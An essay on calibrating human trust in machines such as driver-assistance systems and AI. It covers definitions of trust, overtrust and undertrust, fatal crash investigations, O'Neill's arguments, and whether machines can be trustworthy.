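# Calibrating human trust to the trustworthiness of machines

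## What do trust, trustworthiness and calibration mean?

Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts a machine and what the machine can do. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with technical systems, developed the idea for automatic controllers and autopilots, and others have since applied it to robots, driver-assistance systems and AI programs such as chatbots. Calibration fails when a person trusts a machine more or less than its abilities warrant.

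A crash in San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February 2024 shows what these terms need to distinguish. A Ford Mustang Mach-E heading east on Interstate 10 with BlueCruise switched on struck a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes BlueCruise as a system that keeps a car in its lane, manages its speed and slows it behind other vehicles while the driver's hands are off the wheel. *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026) reports that neither the Ford's driver nor the automation braked or steered away, and that the navigation system had probably distracted the driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named drivers' "overreliance" on automation as a contributing factor in this crash and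 in one in Philadelphia eight days later, in which the driver was drunk.

Ford replied that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. Both findings can be true. Reliability is how often and how consistently a system does a stated task correctly under stated conditions, and holding a lane is a different task from stopping for a stationary car at night. A driver who has watched the system hold the lane for hundreds of miles has good evidence about lane-keeping but very little about whether the system will stop for a stationary car.

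It is less clear what the driver was thinking. The trade site CarComplaints, in *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*, reports that the driver received two alerts to watch the road in the half-minute before the impact. The driver may have believed that the car would stop by itself, or may not have been thinking about the car at all. Investigators can establish that the driver left the task to the machine, but they can only infer from this that the driver trusted it too much.

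### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

The most influential definition of trust comes from research on people in organisations. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define it as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The first party, the trustor, is willing because they expect the second, the trustee, to do something that matters to the trustor. This willingness does not depend on the trustor being able to monitor or control the trustee.

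Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, applied the idea to machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, report that this is now the most common definition in research on people and AI.

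The two definitions differ slightly. Lee and See class willingness to be vulnerable as an intention, which is one step closer to action than an attitude, while Mayer and colleagues call it an attitude and insist that merely holding it carries no risk. The two can be combined fairly easily by defining trust as the expectation that a trustee will help one reach a goal under uncertainty, together with a willingness to be vulnerable to the trustee. There is no occasion for trust without both uncertainty and vulnerability. Mayer and colleagues also assumed a trustee who seems to act from its own will, a condition that Lee and See drop. Some philosophers would keep a similar condition and say that people can only rely on machines, not trust them, but people plainly hold this attitude towards machines, whether or not it is trust in the full sense.

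Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a machine's output, or leaving a task to it, whatever one's attitude. Lee and See place trust in a sequence that runs from beliefs to attitude to intention to action. A driver believes that the car brakes for obstacles, feels confident in it, decides to check the map and looks down. Factors such as workload, time pressure and the driver's confidence in their own skill can interrupt the sequence at any point. Mayer and colleagues describe one such interruption as a threshold. People act on their trust only if it exceeds the risk they perceive in the situation. A driver with the same amount of trust may therefore rely on the car when the road is empty but not in heavy traffic.

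Trust can exist without reliance. Lee and See describe operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it but do not have time to engage it. Reliance can also exist without trust. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who does not trust a colleague but appears to, because he cooperates knowing that a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm.

There is some evidence that people's stated trust in AI also differs from their behaviour. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-cultural preprint whose participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgements about as much after advice from either. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who trust AI less may still trust it to some degree, and some researchers would call a change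 of mind after advice persuasion rather than trust. But it is a reason to be wary of inferring attitudes from behaviour, or predicting behaviour from questionnaires.

### Actual and perceived trustworthiness

Actual trustworthiness consists of the properties that make a trustee deserve trust. Perceived trustworthiness is the trustor's judgement of those properties, and it may be wrong. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of a person who sees a chatbot write excellent poetry several times and concludes that it is highly competent. This conclusion gives the person a basis for trust, but it may be far too broad if they next ask the chatbot for a drug dosage.

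Two groups of researchers use the word "trustworthiness" for these two different things. Psychologists usually mean the perceived kind, because they want to explain why a person trusts, and properties that the person never notices cannot explain that. Mayer and colleagues attribute trust to the trustee's ability, benevolence and integrity, but they label these "Factors of Perceived Trustworthiness" in their model. Their definitions also refer to perception. For instance, they define benevolence as the extent to which the trustee "is believed to want to do good" to the trustor.

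Ethicists and regulators usually mean actual rather than perceived trustworthiness, because they ask whether a system deserves trust and what its makers must do to make it trustworthy. Everett and colleagues cite the European Commission's guidelines, which define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. The public could be suspicious of a system that meets all of these requirements, or like one that doesn't.

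The two senses of "trustworthiness" can mislead readers. If a psychologist reports that a warmer voice increased a robot's trustworthiness, they mean that listeners rated the robot higher. A reader who uses the word as ethicists do would think the robot now deserved more trust, which a change of voice could hardly achieve. Everett and colleagues point out that developers can build a safe and reliable system but cannot program people's trust in it, because people form that trust from their own impressions. Observers differ even in how accurate they think the same system is.

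Lee and See adapt Mayer's three factors to machines as performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). But when they compare trust with the machine itself, they use its capability and write "trustworthiness" in brackets underneath. Reliability is clearly part of what makes a machine deserve trust, but researchers still disagree about whether anything else is.

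### Trust to do what?

Mayer and colleagues observe that the question "Do you trust them?" must be followed by "trust them to do what?" Their example is a specialist whose colleagues trust her with technical analysis but would not trust her to make first contact with an important customer. Philosophers express this by treating trust as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B to do X. In Annette Baier's version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, A trusts B with some valued item C. The encyclopedia also records Karen Jones's objection that the three-place analysis leaves out a basic sort of trust that terror often undermines. Her objection may well hold for trust among people, but it has less force when someone gives a machine a particular job.

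In the San Antonio case, the driver is A, BlueCruise is B, and whether the trust was reasonable depends on X. Trusting BlueCruise to keep the lane may have been quite reasonable, but on the evidence of that night, trusting it to stop for a stationary vehicle was not.

The phrase "trust in AI" leaves out what the AI is trusted to do and barely specifies which AI is meant. It covers chatbots, medical image classifiers and autonomous weapons, and Everett and colleagues conclude that it does not refer to one thing, since trust varies with the system, the person and the context. Trust this general also cannot be checked for calibration, because if a survey respondent says that they trust AI "somewhat", no fact about any machine could show that the answer is too high or too low. The answer can be compared with a machine's reliability only if the question names a system, a task and the conditions.

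### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe three properties of well-matched trust and illustrate the first two with a diagram. The horizontal axis shows what the automation can do, and the vertical axis shows how much the person trusts it. A diagonal line rises from where both are low to where both are high. Trust is calibrated along this line because it equals the system's capability. Points above the line represent overtrust, where trust exceeds what the system can do, and points below it represent undertrust, where trust falls short.

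Lee and See call the lower region "distrust", but "undertrust" is the safer word. Distrust may be a separate attitude rather than just a low level of trust. When Scharowski and colleagues had 1,485 people rate trustworthy and untrustworthy AI on the field's most common trust questionnaire, a model with two factors, trust and distrust, fitted the answers better than a model with one. A person can also trust a good system too little without actively suspecting it. Undertrust is also an error by definition, which distrust is not, since a person may be right to distrust a bad system.

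Calibration, then, is the closeness of trust to capability. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between different levels of capability, and the two can come apart. Imagine three systems that do a task correctly 60, 80 and 100 per cent of the time, and a person who expects 80 per cent from each. Averaged over the three, the expectation is exactly right. But this person overtrusts the worst system, undertrusts the best one and has no resolution whatever. Someone who expects 50, 70 and 90 per cent has excellent resolution and undertrusts all three by ten points. (The example cheats a little by stating trust in percentages. Most questionnaires do not, so a study has to find some way of putting trust and reliability on a common scale.)

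Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of to the system as a whole. Lee and See divide it into functional and temporal specificity. Tesla's Autopilot combines a cruise control, which holds speed and distance, with Autosteer, which holds the lane. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator of vehicle safety, examined 446 Autopilot crashes in detail. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 55 in which the driver had apparently switched off Autosteer by turning the wheel, perhaps without knowing it, while the cruise control stayed on. In 43 of these, the crash came less than five seconds later. A driver with high functional specificity would have trusted the car to hold its speed but, from that moment, not to steer. A driver who trusted "Autopilot" as a single thing would have had no reason to change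 anything.

Temporal specificity concerns moment-to-moment changes in what the system can do. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) counts 145 crashes in which cars on Autopilot left the road where grip was poor, for example in the wet. Well-matched trust would fall when the rain starts and recover when the road dries, while trust based only on the system's long-run record would not change.

Overall, NHTSA found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, which amounts to overtrust. The agency thought the product's name might encourage this. These files cover only crashes, and NHTSA says the true crash rate is uncertain because Tesla's data are incomplete. The files show that overtrust occurs and can kill people, but not how many drivers overtrust Autopilot.

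A person's trust can match a machine's trustworthiness by luck, for instance if they trust every machine heavily and happen to own a good one. The stricter term "warranted trust" excludes this case because it requires that the machine's actual trustworthiness cause the trust.

### Misuse and disuse

Concern about misplaced trust in machines arose in research on industrial automation. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn and colleagues (2021) trace the empirical work to papers by Muir in the 1980s and by Lee and Moray in the early 1990s, including experiments in which people ran pasteurization controllers with a bonus at stake. Pilots faced the same problem, since they had to decide when to leave an autopilot alone and when to take over.

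Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced the usual terms for the resulting errors of behaviour, misuse and disuse. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring it properly. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation that would have helped. Lee and See describe cases of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefits.

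According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and designers are often to blame because they ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose that a fault occurs in one check out of 1,000, and that an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1 per cent of the checks where nothing is wrong. In 1,000 checks it will sound about eleven times, only once for a real fault, so an operator who expects the next alarm to be false will be right about ten times in eleven. Whether that is undertrust depends again on X, what the alarm is trusted to do. The alarm is perfect at sounding whenever there is a fault but poor at sounding only when there is one. The operator's low opinion of it in the second respect is well calibrated, even if ignoring the alarm altogether would one day be disastrous.

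Misuse and disuse are patterns of behaviour, so they do not correspond exactly to overtrust and undertrust. Lee and See say only that overtrust may lead to misuse, and too little trust to disuse. Many experiments on AI advice score single decisions. In these experiments, over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong, under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right, and appropriate reliance means avoiding both. By that standard, even a perfectly calibrated person will make mistakes. If a system is right 95 times in 100 and nothing distinguishes the five errors, someone who always follows it will over-rely on it five times without trusting it more than it deserves.

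## Why should people not trust what is untrustworthy?

Calling overtrust and undertrust errors assumes that trust should match trustworthiness. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that it should since her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures. She was discussing doctors, bankers, journalists and politicians rather than machines, and responding to complaints that the public had lost trust in its institutions and that somebody should rebuild it.

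### O'Neill's argument

O'Neill argues in *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009) that trust is valuable to the person who gives it only if it is well placed. Misplaced trust can benefit someone else instead. The fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, gained from the trust of investors, some of them professionals, who gave him billions.

More trust is not good in itself, since more trust in Madoff would have ruined more savers. In her 2013 TED talk, *What we don't understand about trust*, O'Neill therefore calls more trust "a stupid aim". She wants people to place and refuse trust intelligently.

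To avoid trusting what is untrustworthy, O'Neill thinks, like Mayer and colleagues, that people have to judge trustworthiness for a particular task. She would want to know whether the person is competent at that task, honest and reliable. According to the University of Cambridge's *O'Neill 1*, which summarises the thinking behind the Reith Lectures, she holds that people already know they can trust some others in some contexts, and that a general attitude of suspicion is unjustified.

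Other people's trust is poor evidence of trustworthiness, which is why O'Neill gives little weight to opinion polls. She answers the advertiser's claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong with "they jolly well can".

The argument ends with the duties of those who want to be trusted. Because other people give trust, those who want it cannot rebuild it themselves, but they can be trustworthy and offer evidence of it that people can use. O'Neill's example is the shop where she buys her socks, which takes back any pair without question. This makes the shop vulnerable to her, and she takes this as good evidence that it has confidence in what it sells.

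The word "only" is the weak point in O'Neill's claim. A driver who looks away from the road while an unreliable system steers will usually get home safely and benefit from the rest. Her claim therefore has to be about the expected value of trust, not how each occasion turns out. Read this way, it applies fairly well to machines. But she relies mainly on examples to show what is wrong with misplaced trust, and it can be wrong for several reasons. It can do harm, involve ignoring evidence, result from manipulation, or reward people who make bad products. These reasons apply to different people and are not equally strong.

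### Harm, and how much reliability is enough

The most obvious reason is that misplaced trust can cause harm. *Overtrusting robots*, a research agenda by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues that grew out of a 2020 workshop, describes both physical harms, such as injuries, and psychological ones, such as manipulation. It cites work by Wagner and colleagues on children who use robotic exoskeletons, which are powered frames worn on the body. A child may expect the frame to do more than it can, and the parents may be too emotionally invested to assess the risk properly.

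How reliable a system needs to be depends on how much harm its errors can do. A film recommender that is wrong half the time wastes a few evenings, while a program that was wrong half the time about drug doses would kill people.

Suppose a correct output gains the user G, a wrong one loses them L, and not using the system gains and loses nothing. If the system is right with probability p, relying on it is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive when p exceeds L/(G + L). If G and L are both 1, the threshold is 0.5, and a user who relies on a system that is right 80 per cent of the time gains 0.6 per use on average. If G is 1 and L is 9, the threshold is 0.9, and a user who relies on the same system loses 1 per use on average.

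Often a person must make a decision with or without the system, so whether to rely on it depends on whether the system or the person is right more often. Sometimes the person can also check the system's output before acting on it. The table below gives the average result per decision for a system that is right 80 per cent of the time and a person who is right 70 per cent of the time. It assumes that checking lowers the result by 0.3 and catches every error, so that the person can discard the wrong outputs.

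| What the person does | A mistake costs 1 | A mistake costs 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on the system | 0.6 | −1.0 |
| Relies on their own judgement | 0.4 | −2.0 |
| Does neither | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the system and checks every output | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The best policy is to rely on the system without checking when mistakes do little harm, and to check everything when they do serious harm. If the person can neither check nor abstain, they should follow the system even when mistakes do serious harm. The system falls well short of the 0.9 threshold, but the person's own judgement is worse. When the only choice is between the system and the person, the better choice is whichever is right more often, regardless of the stakes, as long as a mistake does the same harm whoever makes it.

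The figures are invented, and real cases are harder in at least two ways. First, the relevant p is the system's chance of being right in the case at hand, which can be much lower than its long-run average. Second, L has to include other people's losses. The driver of the Honda in San Antonio had not agreed to rely on BlueCruise. Drivers who count only their own risk when deciding whether to rely on the system will set the threshold too low.

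The threshold also shows that declining to use a system is not necessarily undertrust. A person can correctly believe that a system is right 80 per cent of the time and still refuse to let it choose a drug dose. Suppose instead that someone knows the system is right 80 per cent of the time but puts the loss from a mistake at 1 when it is really 9. This is overtrust on a definition that Aroyo and colleagues quote from Wagner and colleagues, which covers anyone who underestimates either the chance of a mistake or the loss from one. On Lee and See's definition, the person's trust matches the system's capability, but their idea of the danger is wrong. Lee and See's usage seems preferable, if only because the two errors need different remedies, and telling this person how accurate the system is would not help.

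### Trust that ignores evidence

The argument from harm gives no reason to object to trust that matches a system's trustworthiness only by luck, even though such trust is not warranted. For example, someone who trusts every navigation app completely and happens to use an excellent one comes to no harm.

Carter, in *On Behalf of a Bi-Level Account of Trust*, offers an explanation of what is wrong with such trust. He treats trusting as a performance with an aim, adapting the philosopher Ernest Sosa's account of belief. Sosa's usual example is an archer, who can hit the target by luck or through skill. The shot is "apt" only if it hits through skill. The owner of the navigation app likewise succeeded by luck, so their trust was not apt.

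The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in someone trustworthy. People can have either without the other. The owner of the app has well-grounded trust without justification. An investor who studied a fund's accounts carefully, and could not have known that they were forged, has justified trust that is not well grounded. This investor loses their money but made no mistake in handling the evidence.

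Trust can be sensible even when people have not collected evidence first, and O'Neill does not require them to. Most sensible trust is like this. Nobody inspects the control software before getting into a lift, for example. O'Neill thinks that a shopper who knows little about computers can reasonably go by the specification, the brand name and the guarantee. These signs can mislead, but they have some connection with quality.

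A more modest demand is that trust should change in response to relevant evidence. O'Neill objects to general attitudes because people can hold them whatever the evidence shows. Makers update their software and users take it to new places, so someone whose trust cannot fall will keep relying on a system after it gets worse. The epistemic reason therefore matters in large part because insensitive trust is likely to do harm later. But it adds to the argument from harm, because it lets us identify bad trust before anything has gone wrong.

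### Makers who profit from undeserved trust

Makers can encourage trust that their systems do not deserve. In *The possibility of sustaining trust*, Baier (1994) considers it uncontroversial that betraying trust one has encouraged is a grave moral wrong. If so, a company that invites people to trust a machine with a task it cannot do has wronged them as well as sold them a poor product.

Aroyo and colleagues give the example of robots built to seem empathetic so that users believe in the empathy and respond as the designer wants. They also cite an experiment in which a robot obtained sensitive personal information from people and got them to gamble money. They argue that designers can deceive people through negligence as well as on purpose, because people readily attribute intentions to machines and designers ought to allow for this. "Manipulation" is too strong a word for the negligent cases.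 A company that gives a driver-assistance system a flattering name without considering how drivers will interpret it has been careless, which is a lesser wrong than manipulation even if it leads to the same crashes.

A system that deserves trust can still win it in a bad way. Suppose a friendly voice leads people to trust an excellent medical program. The program deserves their trust, and the maker might say, with some justice, that the voice only helped them overcome a groundless fear. But the voice gave them no information about the program, and it would win their trust just as well if the next version were dangerous. The objection to manipulation is much stronger when the system does not deserve the trust.

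It is also an objection to what makers do. A company that manipulates a user wrongs that user, who may not be at fault. For users, the lesson is only to be wary of features that would make them trust a system regardless of its quality.

The argument about rewards also applies to makers. In *Trusting Politicians, Trusting Experts*, O'Neill asks why levels of trust get so much more attention than trustworthiness. She attributes this to businesses, advertisers and political parties, which want to know whom the public trusts and can find out cheaply through polls. They can use the results to improve their messages without looking for evidence that anyone deserves the trust.

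Misplaced trust can distort competition. One carmaker might spend its money on better obstacle detection, while another spends the same amount on advertisements that make drivers feel safe. If drivers base their trust on the advertisements, the second company will sell more cars, and the first will have a reason to copy it. The first company's spending pays off only if drivers can tell which car detects obstacles better.

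This is weak advice for an individual, because one buyer's trust makes no noticeable difference to what a carmaker does. It matters more for a hospital group that buys for thousands of patients, or a regulator or reviewer whose opinion many buyers follow. General suspicion would not help, because if everyone distrusted all driving systems equally, the careful company would again gain nothing from its care. It benefits when people can tell better systems from worse ones, an ability called resolution. All of this is economic reasoning, not an experimental result. O'Neill thinks that research on which forms of accountability make institutions more trustworthy would be far more useful than surveys of trust, but also far more difficult.

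### The cost of refusing a good system

O'Neill pairs the Madoff case with one of misplaced mistrust. Some parents, particularly in Germany and the UK, refused the MMR vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella because they wrongly believed the vaccine was more dangerous than measles. This put other people's children at risk of measles as well as their own.

Undertrust of a machine can be as harmful as overtrust. Suppose the person in the table, who is right 70 per cent of the time, must make 100 decisions, gaining 1 for each correct decision and losing 9 for each mistake. If they refuse the system that is right 80 per cent of the time, they will make ten more mistakes than they needed to. Each of these turns a gain of 1 into a loss of 9, so they end up 100 worse off. An expert who is right 90 per cent of the time but defers to the same system also makes ten unnecessary mistakes and ends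 up 100 worse off.

Even so, people who write about trust tend to worry more about placing too much of it. In the same essay on politicians and experts, O'Neill says that avoiding trust in the untrustworthy matters "even more" than placing trust well. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that philosophers have concentrated on misplaced trust because they think it does more harm. Giving it priority makes sense when a wrong output can do far more damage than a right one can do good, and when people can safely do without the system. Neither condition held for the MMR vaccine, and there is no reason to assume that they hold for machines in general.

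Undertrust may also get less attention because it is harder to see. When a car crashes with its driver-assistance system switched on, investigators can find out what the system did. It is much harder to identify a crash that the system would have prevented if the driver had not switched it off. People who use a bad system will eventually see it make mistakes, but undertrust can perpetuate itself because it keeps people from using a good system and seeing it succeed.

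There is some evidence that people trust each other too little. *Trust as a personal resource*, by Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues, discusses why people tend to underestimate how trustworthy others are, and concludes that trust works best as a conditional strategy built on a generally trusting disposition. The same bias may not apply to machines, and some experiments suggest that people trust robots too much. But without trust, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* puts it, people "could achieve few of our goals and would know very little".

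Undertrusting a machine is less serious in one respect than undertrusting a person, because the machine is not injured by it. According to *The Routledge Handbook of Trust and Philosophy* (2020), someone who discovers that they have wrongly distrusted another person should feel remorse and apologise, whereas a mistake about reliability normally calls for neither. A doctor who wrongly distrusts a diagnostic program owes it no apology, though the doctor may owe one to its developers after accusing them of lying about it. Undertrust can still harm other people, such as a patient whose tumour is missed because the doctor ignored a good program.

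The other reasons apply to undertrust too. A person who keeps refusing a system despite good evidence that it is trustworthy is handling evidence as badly as one who keeps trusting a poor system. Someone who spreads false stories about a safe vaccine is manipulating people, just as someone who sells a useless vaccine is.

### Can trust properly go beyond the evidence?

Some philosophers would say O'Neill makes trust sound too much like a calculation. According to *Baier's Hume*, a chapter on Annette Baier's work, she holds that trust usually begins without any choice, so what needs explaining is why people stop trusting or trust more widely. In her lecture *Trust*, Baier says that when we trust people, we believe in their goodwill and competence, so we are willing to stay within their power and leave some things to their discretion.

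In Karen Jones's early work, as the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it, trust is a kind of optimism about another person's goodwill and competence, together with an expectation that they will be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. This optimism can reasonably go further than the evidence. If a man is accused of theft, a good friend will believe in his innocence beyond what the evidence shows, without hiring a detective to settle the remaining doubt.

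Trust between people can go beyond the evidence partly because checking has a drawback. The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that, perhaps after a certain threshold, the more people monitor and constrain someone, the less they trust them. But according to *Baier's Hume*, Baier thinks trust can go wrong through refusing all checks for fear of giving offence, as well as through constant checking.

Very little of this applies to a machine. A car is not offended when its driver watches the road, and it has no goodwill for the driver to be optimistic about. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar point about alarm clocks, whose owners may be disappointed when they break but have not been betrayed. Checking a machine takes time and attention, which the earlier table already includes, but it does not damage a relationship. Somebody has to use a new machine before there is much evidence about it,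 which is a reason to try it first where mistakes would do little harm, but hardly to feel confident in it.

The argument has more force for the company behind the machine, because a company consists of people who can know that customers are counting on them. Simion and Willard-Kyle argue that people are entitled to trust someone to do something, without any positive evidence, as long as an operative norm requires that person to do it and there is no reason to think they won't. If the law requires carmakers to sell cars with working brakes, a buyer may reasonably trust the maker to have fitted them. The entitlement covers only what the norm requires, so a rule about brakes does not entitle a driver to assume that a lane-keeping system will stop for a stationary car. News of crashes would also count as a reason to doubt that the maker had done what the norm requires.

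### Can trust make its object trustworthy?

A harder objection for O'Neill is that trusting people sometimes improves them. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust, and the Stanford Encyclopedia traces the idea to H. J. N. Horsburgh in 1960 and Philip Pettit in 1995. In its example, which comes from Victoria McGeer, parents who think their teenagers may well abuse their trust still leave them with the house or the family car, because they hope that being trusted will make the teenagers more responsible in time.

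These parents know that the teenagers are not yet trustworthy, and they accept more risk than the present odds justify for the sake of a later benefit. This is an exception to the claim that trust is valuable only when it is well placed. In the earlier calculation, relying on the 80 per cent system lost 1 on average when a mistake lost 9. Relying on a person with the same average loss is still worthwhile if being trusted improves their future conduct by an amount worth more than 1.

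The teenagers improve because they know their parents are relying on them and treat this as a reason to behave. McGeer and Pettit generalise this into an account of trustworthiness, on which a trustworthy person responds to the fact that someone is relying on them. A driver's faith in a braking system does not make it stop the car any sooner, so in its case the extra term in the calculation is zero.

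Some machines improve with use because their makers collect data and retrain them. A suspicious user who reports every error provides more useful data for retraining than a trusting user who accepts everything. Developers therefore do not need users to trust a system more than is warranted in order to improve it.

Customers might improve a company by trusting it, since its engineers and managers may well feel an obligation to people who depend on their work. But a company will find it hard to tell which customers trust it, because a trusting buyer and a resigned one pay the same price. According to a chapter on institutions in *The Routledge Handbook of Trust and Philosophy*, the mechanisms that work between two people or in small communities are often unavailable when someone trusts an institution. Parents who lend a teenager the car can see a dent and take away the keys, while a customer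 may never learn how a company responded to their trust. If customers go on trusting a company whatever it does, they remove its commercial reason to improve.

A company can more usefully make itself vulnerable first, as O'Neill's sock shop did. A carmaker that agreed to pay for every crash while its system was steering would lose money if the system were bad, so drivers could take the offer as evidence that the system was good. The evidence would not be conclusive, because a carmaker that overestimated its system might make the same offer in good faith. Drivers would also be less protected than O'Neill, who can return her socks, because payment cannot undo a crash.

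## Can a machine be trustworthy, or only reliable?

Suppose an elderly man rates his care robot highly on a trust questionnaire, and the robot reminds him to take his pills at the right time on 99 days out of 100. If only reliability can make a machine deserve trust, a researcher need only compare his trust with the robot's success rate, and the two seem to match quite well. But he may trust the robot partly because he believes it cares about him. No success rate could support that belief, and a researcher who looks only at the reminders will overlook it.

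Sceptics hold that a machine cannot be trustworthy, and that people can only rely on it. Human factors researchers use "reliance" to mean a kind of behaviour, but philosophers in this debate also use it for the attitude of someone who simply expects a thing to work.

### The sceptical case

The question became political in 2019, when an expert group set up by the European Commission published guidelines for trustworthy AI. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) objects that the group applied the word "trustworthy" to the technology itself as well as to the people and organisations behind it. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, called the guiding idea "conceptual nonsense" in an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He wrote that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

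Ryan divides trust into five parts. When A trusts B to do X, A is confident that B will do it, believes that B is competent, and is vulnerable to what B does. These three parts can all be true of a passenger and a self-driving car. But A may also feel betrayed if B fails, and A expects B to act from a suitable motive. Ryan thinks machines don't meet these last two conditions.

A broken alarm clock does not betray its owner. Ryan takes a harder case from Tavani, who imagines that his wife needs to get to hospital and a car's robot chauffeur will not drive through a red light. Tavani feels let down but concedes that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its programming did not allow it to do anything else.

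The claim about motives depends on an example from Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats the women on his staff well, but only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him, and his record may be as good as that of an employer who respects his staff, but he is not trustworthy. This is a good but not conclusive reason to think that trustworthiness in people is more than a success rate. Someone could reply that the women only doubt how reliable he would be under other conditions, such as a change in the law. But they might think no better of him if they knew that the law would never change.

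Ryan accepts that engineers could program a machine with states that work like motives, but he argues that nothing matters to the machine. It therefore cannot have the goodwill that, on Baier's account, we expect from those we trust, or be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it. Other philosophers say that trusting people means expecting them to do what they ought to do. Ryan replies that a trustee must then be able to understand the expectation and be a proper target of blame, and that machines meet neither condition.

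Katherine Hawley's account requires less psychology. As *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Simion and Kelp, 2023) describes it, a trustworthy person keeps their commitments and avoids making any they cannot keep, whatever their motives. Hawley imagines a colleague who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. The others may come to rely on the sandwiches and be disappointed when there are none, but they have no right to feel betrayed, because he never committed to bringing them. A navigation program is like this colleague. It may have given good directions every day for a year without ever committing to do so, although its maker may have made some commitment on its behalf.

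Ryan also rejects the phrase "trustworthy AI" on moral grounds, because he fears that it shifts responsibility from companies to their products. Matthias had argued that nobody controls a learning machine well enough to be responsible for what it does. Ryan answers that companies are responsible for the harm their products cause, even when the designers did not foresee how a product would behave. He adds that if carmakers could blame a car's software, they would probably release the software sooner and test it less. His worry about the phrase is sensible, but it does not show that machines cannot be trustworthy, since people can call a bridge trustworthy and still hold its builder responsible if it collapses.

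This dispute is partly about words. Ryan recognises a "rational" account of trust, which holds that trusting someone is just predicting that they will do as expected. He agrees that AI can meet its conditions but denies that it describes trust. Lee and See's definition, an expectation of help under uncertainty and vulnerability, is close to the account he rejects, so in his terms many experiments on trust in automation have been about reliance, though their results would be the same under either name.

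Ryan's view even makes calibration easier to define. He cites O'Neill's observation that competent people with the same evidence should reach the same judgement of someone's reliability, but may still differ over whether to trust them. If people's attitude to a machine is only a judgement of its reliability, there is a right answer for it to match. Ryan's view also implies that people who expect more than reliability are mistaken. The man who thinks his robot cares about him is wrong even if its reminders always come on time.

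### Can a machine have obligations?

Simion and Kelp think the sceptics have built too much human psychology into trustworthiness. On their account, to be trustworthy is to have a strong disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and a machine can have obligations because it has functions. For example, the function of a heart is to pump blood, so we can say that it should pump, and that it is malfunctioning if it stops, without attributing goodwill to it.

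An object's function can come from its designer's intentions or from its history. A designer gives a knife the function of cutting by intending it to cut. Knives also have that function because earlier knives cut things, which was useful to people and is partly why knives still exist. Philosophers call a function that comes from this kind of history an etiological function.

Whether a machine's commitments come from its design or its history matters when the design is bad. Simion and Kelp imagine a program for diagnosing cancer that works as its designer planned but, because of that design, cannot recognise the most ordinary tumours. If a machine's commitments came only from its design, as on one way of extending Hawley's account to AI, this program would be as trustworthy as one that finds the tumours. Simion and Kelp avoid this result by saying that programs of this type exist because they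 recognise tumours, and that history determines a program's commitments when it conflicts with design. They also doubt Hawley's idea that one can be trustworthy by avoiding commitments, since a self-driving car that never takes on the job of driving anyone anywhere breaks no commitments but is hardly trustworthy.

The account also gives a reason for the long lists of virtues in official guidelines. Whether an AI system needs to be explainable, for instance, depends on what it is for. Simion and Kelp think that a credit-scoring program should be, because people need to know why a lender refused them a mortgage in order to improve their chances. They think that a diagnostic program need not be explainable to patients, who would understand little of the explanation anyway. (Some patients would dispute that.)

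In *Trustworthy AI* (2024), Kelp and Simion reply to their critics and use Hawley's sandwich case to support their own view. They argue that the case shows a difference between two kinds of expectation. The man's colleagues can predict that he will bring the sandwiches, but they cannot expect him to in the sense that he ought to. Trust involves the second, normative kind. A driver who brakes has both kinds, predicting that the brakes will work and holding that they should. On this view, trust in a machine is reliance plus a normative expectation, and a machine might even betray someone. If a machine cannot, then trust does not require the possibility of betrayal, since believers who say "In God we trust" do not think that God might let them down.

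The word "should" has two senses here. Brakes that fail and a heart that stops have malfunctioned, and nobody blames them, but a person who breaks a promise has usually done something wrong. Choi made a related objection, that having a function does not oblige a machine to fulfil it. Kelp and Simion reply that a satnav is obliged to give directions only when it is working normally in normal conditions, so one that nobody ever installs has violated nothing. This deals with the unused satnav but does not close the gap between malfunction and wrongdoing. A researcher can probably accept this gap, since a standard for malfunction is enough to assess how well a machine performs.

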